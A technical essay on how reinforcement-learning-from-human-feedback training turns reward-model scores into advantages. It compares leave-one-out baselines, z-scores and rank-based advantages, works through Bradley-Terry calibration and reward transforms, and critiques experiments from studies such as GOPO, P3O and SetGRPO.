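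Benchmarks like these have one correct answer per comparison, so they measure how often the reward model is right, not what share of people prefer a response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) comes closer to measuring that share because several annotators judged each pair. If they split evenly, the Bradley-Terry gap should be near zero. But reward models gave pairs with divided annotators gaps much like those on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. This is a reason to distrust the size of the gaps, but using ranks instead doesn't help, because ranks make the same error by always treating a contested pair as a full step.

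The error can also depend on which model wrote the responses. *CHARM* (2025) compares win rates computed from reward scores with those implied by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The mismatch varied between models, and the reward model overvalued some of them. In a training group, all responses come from the same policy, so any overvaluation they share cancels.

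The choice between leave-one-out and z-scores depends mainly on whether the scale of the errors varies by prompt, which an average over a benchmark can hide. Suppose a model predicts a 75% win rate on a thousand prompts, and the true rate is 95% on the first half and 55% on the second. The model is calibrated on average, but its reward gap of 1.10 should be 2.94 on the first half and 0.20 on the second. Detecting this variation would take repeated judgments of several pairs for each of many prompts.

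*InfAlign* (2024) reports differences in calibration between prompts, but uses "calibration" in another sense. It scored 100 responses from the reference policy to each of ten prompts and compared each score with the response's rank among the 100. For most prompts, the relationship between score and rank clearly deviated from a straight line, by varying amounts. This could happen even with a reward whose gaps predicted every preference rate perfectly, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require rewards to be evenly spread. The result shows that replacing scores with ranks changes the reward differently for each prompt, but it doesn't show which version is better.

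### Gaps that come from the way the data were collected

Developers often build preference pairs by sampling several responses and labelling the best one as chosen. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that the gap in fitted reward between two responses then grows linearly with the number of samples $N$. The gap grows faster when the sampling model gives more probability to responses ranked between the two.

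A simple case shows why. Suppose the chosen response is the best of $N$ samples, the rejected one is a fresh sample, and no two responses are equally good. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random sample. Then $y$ is $N F(y)^{N-1}$ times as likely to appear as the chosen response as it is to appear as the rejected one, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is the logarithm of this ratio:

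$$r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}.$$

The gap between the same two responses, one at the 90th percentile and one at the median, is 1.8 for $N = 4$ and 8.8 for $N = 16$.

The true reward enters this formula only through $F$, so any strictly increasing change of it would produce the same data. Ranks lose no information from the comparisons in this case, because the developer picked the best response without error (the last row of the table). The same isn't true of human labels on randomly chosen pairs.

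### What estimation error supports

Even if the Bradley-Terry model is right, the fitted gaps contain errors. These errors favour ranks less clearly than it might seem, because they can also reverse the order when a gap is small. With 100 direct comparisons, the standard error is about 0.47 for a true gap of 3 and 0.20 for a true gap of 0.1. We can be practically certain of the larger gap's sign but not its size. For the smaller gap, the estimate has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

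Ranks give a small reward gap the same weight as a large one, which is too much weight for the small gap. Average win probabilities handle this kind of error better because they compress large gaps and leave small ones small. They also ignore the same changes of reward as the Bradley-Terry model.

The order is not always reliable on unfamiliar data either. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model as a baseline. It ordered 83% of pairs correctly on held-out translations similar to its training data, but only 59% on a set with idioms and slang, where random scores order 45% correctly. Using only the order does not protect an estimator from these errors.

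Developers can also collect better information about magnitudes. Annotators often grade how much they prefer a response, but Lambert reports that most training recipes keep only which one they preferred. Llama 2 used the grades. If the chosen response scored 5 and the rejected one 2, the loss encouraged a correspondingly larger reward gap. Llama 3 dropped this term because its benefit had diminished at larger scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers the strength of a preference from how long annotators took to decide, unlike methods that assume an exact formula linking time to reward gap. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses data on which of two preferences is stronger. Such data fix part of the order of the reward differences without any assumption about the link, and a rank-based advantage would discard that information.

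### A safe opening and a risky one

The choice of estimator can determine which behaviour a policy learns. Suppose the policy can open a story in two ways. The safe opening always earns a reward of 1, while the risky opening earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Training changes only how often the policy uses each opening, so the reward probabilities after each opening stay fixed.

The risky opening has a higher average than the safe one, 4 against 1, so leave-one-out training favours it. But the safe opening wins 60% of direct contests, so training on average signs favours the safe one, no matter how often the policy already uses it.

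Changing the 10 to 1.5 keeps the three possible rewards in the same order, so rank advantages don't change and still favour the safe opening. The average reward of the risky opening falls to 0.6, so leave-one-out training now favours the safe opening too.

| | Success earns 10 | Success earns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, risky minus safe | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Share of contests in which the risky story has the higher reward | 40% | 40% |
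| Share of judges' votes for the risky story (Bradley-Terry) | 56% | 41% |

Comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a successful risky story beats the safe one in 99.99% of comparisons if it earns 10 and in 62% if it earns 1.5. A failed risky story still beats the safe one 27% of the time, because its reward is only 1 lower. When success earns 10, the risky opening therefore gets most of the votes, even though it has the lower reward in most comparisons. Average win probability would favour it, as mean reward does.

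A developer can choose between the two openings without knowing that the reward is exactly 10, which would take a huge number of comparisons to establish. Given the safe story's lead over a failed one, the risky opening has the higher mean reward whenever success earns more than 2.5. A success worth more than that would win over 82% of comparisons with the safe story, and a hundred judgments would be enough to confirm this if the true rate is near 100%. Comparisons can therefore show which of two actions is better even when they can't give a precise estimate of a large reward gap.

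With z-scores, the direction of training depends on group size. If the policy starts by using each opening half the time and success earns 10, the safe opening's expected z-score is +0.10 in groups of two and −0.20 in groups of eight, so training favors the safe opening in the first case and disfavors it in the second.

### Choosing a transform on purpose

Maximizing the mean Bradley-Terry reward isn't obviously the right goal either. Gaps in this reward are log-odds of winning a comparison, which a developer may not value. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two good responses, which beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about ten. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice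 the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

Their solution keeps the magnitudes but changes them by a chosen rule. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt, and set the goal of making the policy more likely to give good responses:

1. The target policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$.
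2. The best policy for a reward $u$ under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$.
3. The two agree if $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$.
4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is
$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$
where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of the reference response.

Far below the reference, $u$ rises by almost as much as $r$. Above it, $u$ quickly levels off, so the response at 99.9% gains only a factor of 1.01 over the one at 99%. We need to subtract $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ because a nonlinear function of the raw score would depend on the arbitrary constant for each prompt. That constant shifts the score and the reference equally, so it cancels in the difference.

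Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for each prompt, and for harmlessness they used variations of "I can't answer that". The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting policy, according to two separate evaluators. It also reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which the reward model overvalued. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as Lemma 2 predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for all prompts gave worse results than using no transform.

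The reference response also sets how much risk the policy should accept. In the story example with a success worth 10, if the safe story is the reference, the safe opening has a value of −0.69 and the risky one averages −0.79, so the safe one is better. With a reference reward of 5, the values are −4.02 and −3.01, and the risky opening is better. A developer who uses this method has to choose what counts as good enough, while using the raw reward or the rank makes that choice implicitly.

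Transformed rewards can also be combined by adding them. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the sum is the log-probability that a response is good on both counts. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of the two, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw log-odds add up to the same total, but the transformed sum favours the first response, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both.

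*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar choice for image generation. It replaces each reward with the expected win rate against samples from the reference model, estimated by averaging the reward model's predicted win probabilities. Per-prompt shifts cancel here too. Like the log-sigmoid, win rates level off at the top, but they also level off at the bottom, so very bad results count for less. In the story example, with the safe story as the reference, the risky opening has a win rate of 56% and scores higher than the safe story.

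Each of these transforms is useful only with an advantage estimator that responds to it. For a single reward, every one of them is strictly increasing within a prompt, so it leaves rank advantages unchanged. Leave-one-out advantages keep the transform's full effect. Z-scores keep the new relative spacing of the responses within a group but discard its overall scale, so a prompt whose responses are all far above the reference regains the weight that the transform was meant to remove.

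## What do experiments show when the estimator is changed?

Training runs are needed to test whether ignoring a change of reward leads to better responses, since the proofs establish only which changes an estimator ignores. Comparisons between estimators are hard to interpret because changing the estimator usually changes something else too, such as the size of each update or the number of prompts in a batch.

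### Ignoring shifts: P3O against PPO

Wu and colleagues designed P3O to ignore shifts in a prompt's rewards, which affect PPO, by using only the difference between two rewards. In 2023 they compared P3O with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts and on a dialogue dataset. On dialogue, GPT-4 chose P3O's response over PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons.

PPO and P3O differ in more than the invariance. PPO trains a critic and gives each token its own advantage, while P3O has no critic and gives the whole response one advantage. The version of P3O tested here also clips the two responses' probability ratios jointly. Wu and colleagues doubled PPO's batch so that both methods trained on the same number of responses, but this left P3O with half as many prompts. They tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for P3O, which if anything favours PPO.

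For the GPT-4 comparison they took the checkpoint with the highest reward from each method. These checkpoints had moved different distances from the starting policy:

| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.61 |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | 9.8 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Tokens per response | 80 | 89 | 109 |

P3O's larger KL divergence doesn't explain its higher reward. When Wu and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence throughout training on the dialogue task, P3O earned higher reward than PPO at equal divergence, with both a 1B and a 6B model.

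Online DPO also ignores per-prompt shifts, because it samples two responses, labels them with the reward model's preference probabilities and trains on the DPO loss. It reached a higher reward than PPO, but Wu and colleagues describe it as gaining less reward than PPO for a given divergence. Ignoring shifts is therefore not enough to produce P3O's advantage, and some of it probably comes from the other differences.

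A more direct test would add a random constant to each prompt's rewards and train PPO again. The constants would not change P3O's updates, so any drop in PPO's performance would measure how much reacting to shifts hurts it. The ablations in the P3O paper vary the clipping and the KL coefficient instead.

### Ignoring affine maps: a check on frozen groups

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, adapted GRPO to rewards from a language model that grades responses against a rubric. To test positive affine maps, they kept the responses and the policy fixed, replaced each reward $r$ with $ar + b$, and compared the updates before and after. The maps were $0.5r - 1$, $2r + 1$ and $3r - 2$, plus the identity as a control.

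The cosine between the old and new advantages was at least 0.9997, and between the old and new updates at least 0.9995. In exact arithmetic, the z-scores would not change at all, so this part of the check mainly tests the code. (A cosine of 0.9997 is an angle of 1.4 degrees, which is more than rounding would normally produce but too small to matter much in training.)

The check is more informative about SetGRPO's additional step, which decides how much of each group's update to keep. This step uses the derivative of the z-scores with respect to the rewards, and tripling the rewards divides that derivative by three, so exact invariance is not guaranteed. But no group switched between accepted and rejected, and the fraction of the update kept changed by less than 0.001.

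SetGRPO and GRPO thus ignore almost the same changes of reward, but with Qwen3.5-4B, SetGRPO averaged 60.3 on ten benchmarks and GRPO 55.4. The difference comes from how SetGRPO handles random errors in the grades. Huang and colleagues had the same grader score the same responses twice and calculated a plain GRPO update from each set of scores. The two updates pointed in opposing directions (had a negative inner product) in 11.8% of the groups that SetGRPO rejects and 3.5% of the groups it accepts. Discarding the same number of groups at random gave an average of 54.8, so training on fewer groups doesn't explain the gain.

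Comparing estimators by scoring frozen groups twice would also take little compute. One could convert the two sets of grades into leave-one-out, z-scored and rank advantages and see which updates change least. Huang and colleagues did this only for z-scores, and their maps were all affine.

### Using only the order: GOPO against GRPO

GOPO is a cleaner comparison than P3O because Choi and colleagues kept GRPO's objective and replaced only the z-scores with evenly spaced ranks. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on rewards from openly available reward models, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the winner was the policy preferred on most of these criteria.

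The table summarizes GOPO's win rates when both policies had trained for the same number of steps. The averages cover all published checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

| Model | Task | Range | Average | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summaries | 51–62% | 55% | 56% |
| 1.7B | Chat | 47–57% | 51% | 52% |
| 4B | Summaries | 46–60% | 53% | 51% |
| 4B | Chat | 47–60% | 53% | 54% |
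| 8B | Summaries | 52–61% | 57% | 56% |
| 8B | Chat | 46–59% | 53% | 57% |

All the averages favour GOPO, but most of the margins are small. For the 8B model on chat, five of the 24 win rates are below 50%, so Choi and colleagues go too far when they write that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win no matter when training stops. Their confidence intervals come from generating responses several times with different random seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

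On these tasks, GOPO, which discards reward magnitudes, also had a higher average reward throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. This wasn't guaranteed, because training on average signs maximizes the chance of beating another sample, which can favour a response with a lower mean reward.

GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward well before the end of training. On summaries, the 8B model did so at step 100 of 200 and the 1.7B model at step 250 of 500. On chat, the 8B model took 125 of 200 steps. Choi and colleagues then compared these earlier GOPO policies with the final GRPO policies, using GPT-5 as the judge. GOPO's win rate was between 50% and 53% in the five comparisons they report. This suggests that GOPO's main benefit is reaching a given quality sooner.

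The 4B model's summarization results fit this explanation. GOPO won 56% of comparisons over the first 40% of training but only 50% over the last three checkpoints, as if GRPO had caught up. With the 8B model, however, GOPO's win rate showed no such decline, and on chat it was highest near the end.

Choi and colleagues also trained the 1.7B model to follow instructions and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark where a program checks requirements such as avoiding commas. GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training. This result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it compares only the best checkpoint of each method. They also claim that GOPO's responses contain fewer unsupported details, but the evidence is a handful of selected examples.

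### How much of GOPO's speed comes from larger updates?

GOPO's advantages are typically larger than z-scores, so some of its speed could come from longer steps. Choi and colleagues prove a theorem about the effect on the gradient. Write the gradient from one prompt as

$$g = \frac1G\sum_i A_i X_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the contribution of response $i$ before its advantage multiplies it. Let $\xi$ be the random part of $g$, which remains after subtracting the average of $g$ for the given prompt and advantages. If the random parts of the $X_i$ are uncorrelated and all have mean squared length $\sigma_X^2$, the cross terms vanish when we square the sum, which leaves

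$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 = \frac1G\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma_X^2\cdot\frac1G\sum_i A_i^2\Big].$$

In groups of eight, the mean squared advantage is about 1.71 for GOPO and 1 for z-scores, so the random part of the gradient is about 31% longer with GOPO than with z-scores. If the code uses the sample standard deviation to compute the z-scores, their mean square is 7/8 and the difference rises to 40%.

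Choi and colleagues attribute GOPO's success partly to the larger gradient. For small steps, the KL divergence between the old and new policies grows with the square of the step size, so a 31% longer step increases the divergence by about 71%. They report that GOPO's policies did move away from the reference policy faster.

But GRPO could also take longer steps with a higher learning rate. Choi and colleagues used a single learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and didn't train GRPO with matched step sizes. They ended training when GOPO reached a set KL divergence from the reference policy, then compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, when GRPO had probably diverged less. Comparing them at equal divergence, as in the P3O study, would have shown whether using ranks gains more reward for the same divergence. There was also no leave-one-out run, so the experiment can't show whether GRPO did worse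 because it uses reward magnitudes or because it divides them by the standard deviation.

Adam could remove most of this confound, because it largely cancels a factor that is the same for all prompts. Choi and colleagues don't name their optimizer, but if they used Adam, the larger advantages explain less of the speed than the theorem suggests.

Adam wouldn't fully cancel the 31% increase in the advantages, because GOPO keeps GRPO's KL penalty in the loss. The increase has the same effect on the optimum as reducing the penalty coefficient by 24%, so GOPO's policy would move further from the reference even if every step had the same length. Ranks may also make gradients more consistent from one batch to the next, since a single extreme reward can't dominate a group, and Adam takes longer steps when successive gradients are consistent. That would be a real benefit of ranks, but the published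 comparison can't separate it from the effect of the weaker penalty.

Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 would remove the difference in size. RLRR, the rank-based method of Niu and colleagues, effectively does this when it z-scores its ranks.

A second theorem about GOPO is less convincing. Choi and colleagues assume that no $X_i$ is longer than some constant $C$ and show that GOPO's gradient is then never longer than $2C$, while their upper bound for GRPO grows with the group size. They conclude that ranks are more robust in large groups. However, a simpler argument gives z-scores a bound that doesn't grow:

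$$\Big\lVert\frac1G\sum_i A_i^z X_i\Big\rVert \le C\cdot\frac1G\sum_i |A_i^z| \le C\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_i (A_i^z)^2} = C.$$

The same first step gives GOPO a bound of $1.14C$ in groups of eight, so large groups are not a reason to prefer ranks, at least under this assumption.

### Ranks against a transform that keeps the magnitudes

In September 2026, Cui and colleagues compared ranks with other transformations while training a small student model to imitate GPT-5 from its written responses alone. A critic learns alongside the student to score GPT-5's responses above the student's, and GRPO uses the critic's scores as rewards. During the critic's training, a penalty pushes the sorted scores in each group toward the spacing of a normal distribution.

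With this critic, they tried several ways of transforming the rewards before computing advantages. The table shows the average scores that another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave a Qwen2.5-1.5B student's responses. GPT-5's own responses scored 51.2 on the first test set.

| Transformation | Main test set | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain z-scores) | 46.40 | not reported |
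| Favour only the best response | 46.44 | 46.41 |
| Cumulative distribution function | 46.63 | 46.74 |
| Rank | 46.69 | 46.35 |
| Z-scores raised to the power 1.5 | 47.36 | 47.13 |

Ranks did slightly better than plain z-scores and worse than the power transform. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap between ranks and the power transform to the information about magnitudes that ranks discard. The differences are less than one point, and the comparison has no margins of error.

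There is another explanation. The penalty on the critic pushes every group toward the same spacing, and if the critic matched it perfectly, the rewards would depend only on the ranks. The power transform would then be a rank advantage too, but with unequal steps. For a group of eight, the positive advantages would be:

| Spacing | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even ranks, scaled to a mean square of 1 | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
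| Normal spacing, z-scored | 1.66 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Normal spacing with the power transform | 1.81 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The power transform more than doubles the gap between the best and second-best responses, compared with evenly spaced ranks. The real critic matches the target only roughly, so its magnitudes still carry some information. But the gain could come from emphasizing the best and worst responses rather than from using the critic's magnitudes. A rank advantage with the spacing in the last row would test this.

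The power transform's benefit also comes partly from faster learning. With the calibrated critic, it raised the 3B student's score by 2.7 points after one epoch of adversarial training, but only by 0.7 points after two. For the 1.5B student, the gain fell from 1.0 to 0.3 points. If the gap between GOPO and GRPO also shrinks with more training, a comparison that stops early will overstate it.

### Equally accurate reward models with different spreads

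Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that two equally accurate reward models can teach a policy at different speeds. Accuracy measures how often a model puts two responses in the right order. It doesn't measure how far apart their rewards are, which also affects the gradient. With $V$ for the policy's mean reward on a prompt and $s$ for the log-probability gradient, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

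$$\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[(r - V)\,s]\big\rVert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

The left side is the length of the true gradient of expected reward. If the rewards of the policy's responses hardly vary, the gradient is small no matter how accurate the reward model is. For example, dividing every reward by 100 makes the gradient 100 times smaller without changing the reward model's accuracy.

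Leave-one-out advantages keep this dependence on the spread, while z-scores and ranks remove it. With ranks, two reward models that order every group in the same way produce identical updates. Two models with equal accuracy can still produce different updates, because they can misorder different pairs.

Rescaling an update doesn't change how much of it is noise. Suppose each reward contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 1, they account for about 99% of the variance in the observed rewards. That share falls to 50% if their standard deviation is 0.1, and to 1% if it is 0.01. Z-scoring gives all three groups updates of similar size. Ranks have the same problem because errors this large can reorder responses whose true rewards are close. In the last case, leave-one-out makes a small update, so learning is slower but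 the noise does less harm.

When Cui and colleagues trained a 3B student with the original critic, without the penalty on spacing, they found many groups whose scores had little spread. In about 8.5% of groups, the standard deviation was less than 15% of the standard deviation across all groups at that step, and this share barely changed over 1,500 steps. They attribute this to the critic only comparing GPT-5's responses with the student's. For a given average student score, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when all the student's responses score the same. If GPT-5's response scores 1 higher than each of two student responses, the average loss is 0.31, but if it scores 0 higher than one and 2 higher than the other, the average loss is 0.41. The loss therefore doesn't directly train the critic to separate good student responses from bad ones.

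Sampling more responses hardly helped. For a student based on Llama-3.2-1B, doubling the group size reduced the share of low-spread groups from 8.0% to 6.8% and raised the student's score from 42.6 to 42.7.

The penalty on the critic's spacing was more effective. Without the power transform, it raised the 1.5B student's score from 46.4 to 47.4 and the 3B student's from 48.5 to 49.6 after two epochs, although the 3B student scored lower with the penalty after one epoch. GRPO z-scored the rewards in all these runs, so larger updates can't explain the improvement. More likely, the critic separated the student's responses more clearly, so small errors in its scores changed their order less often.
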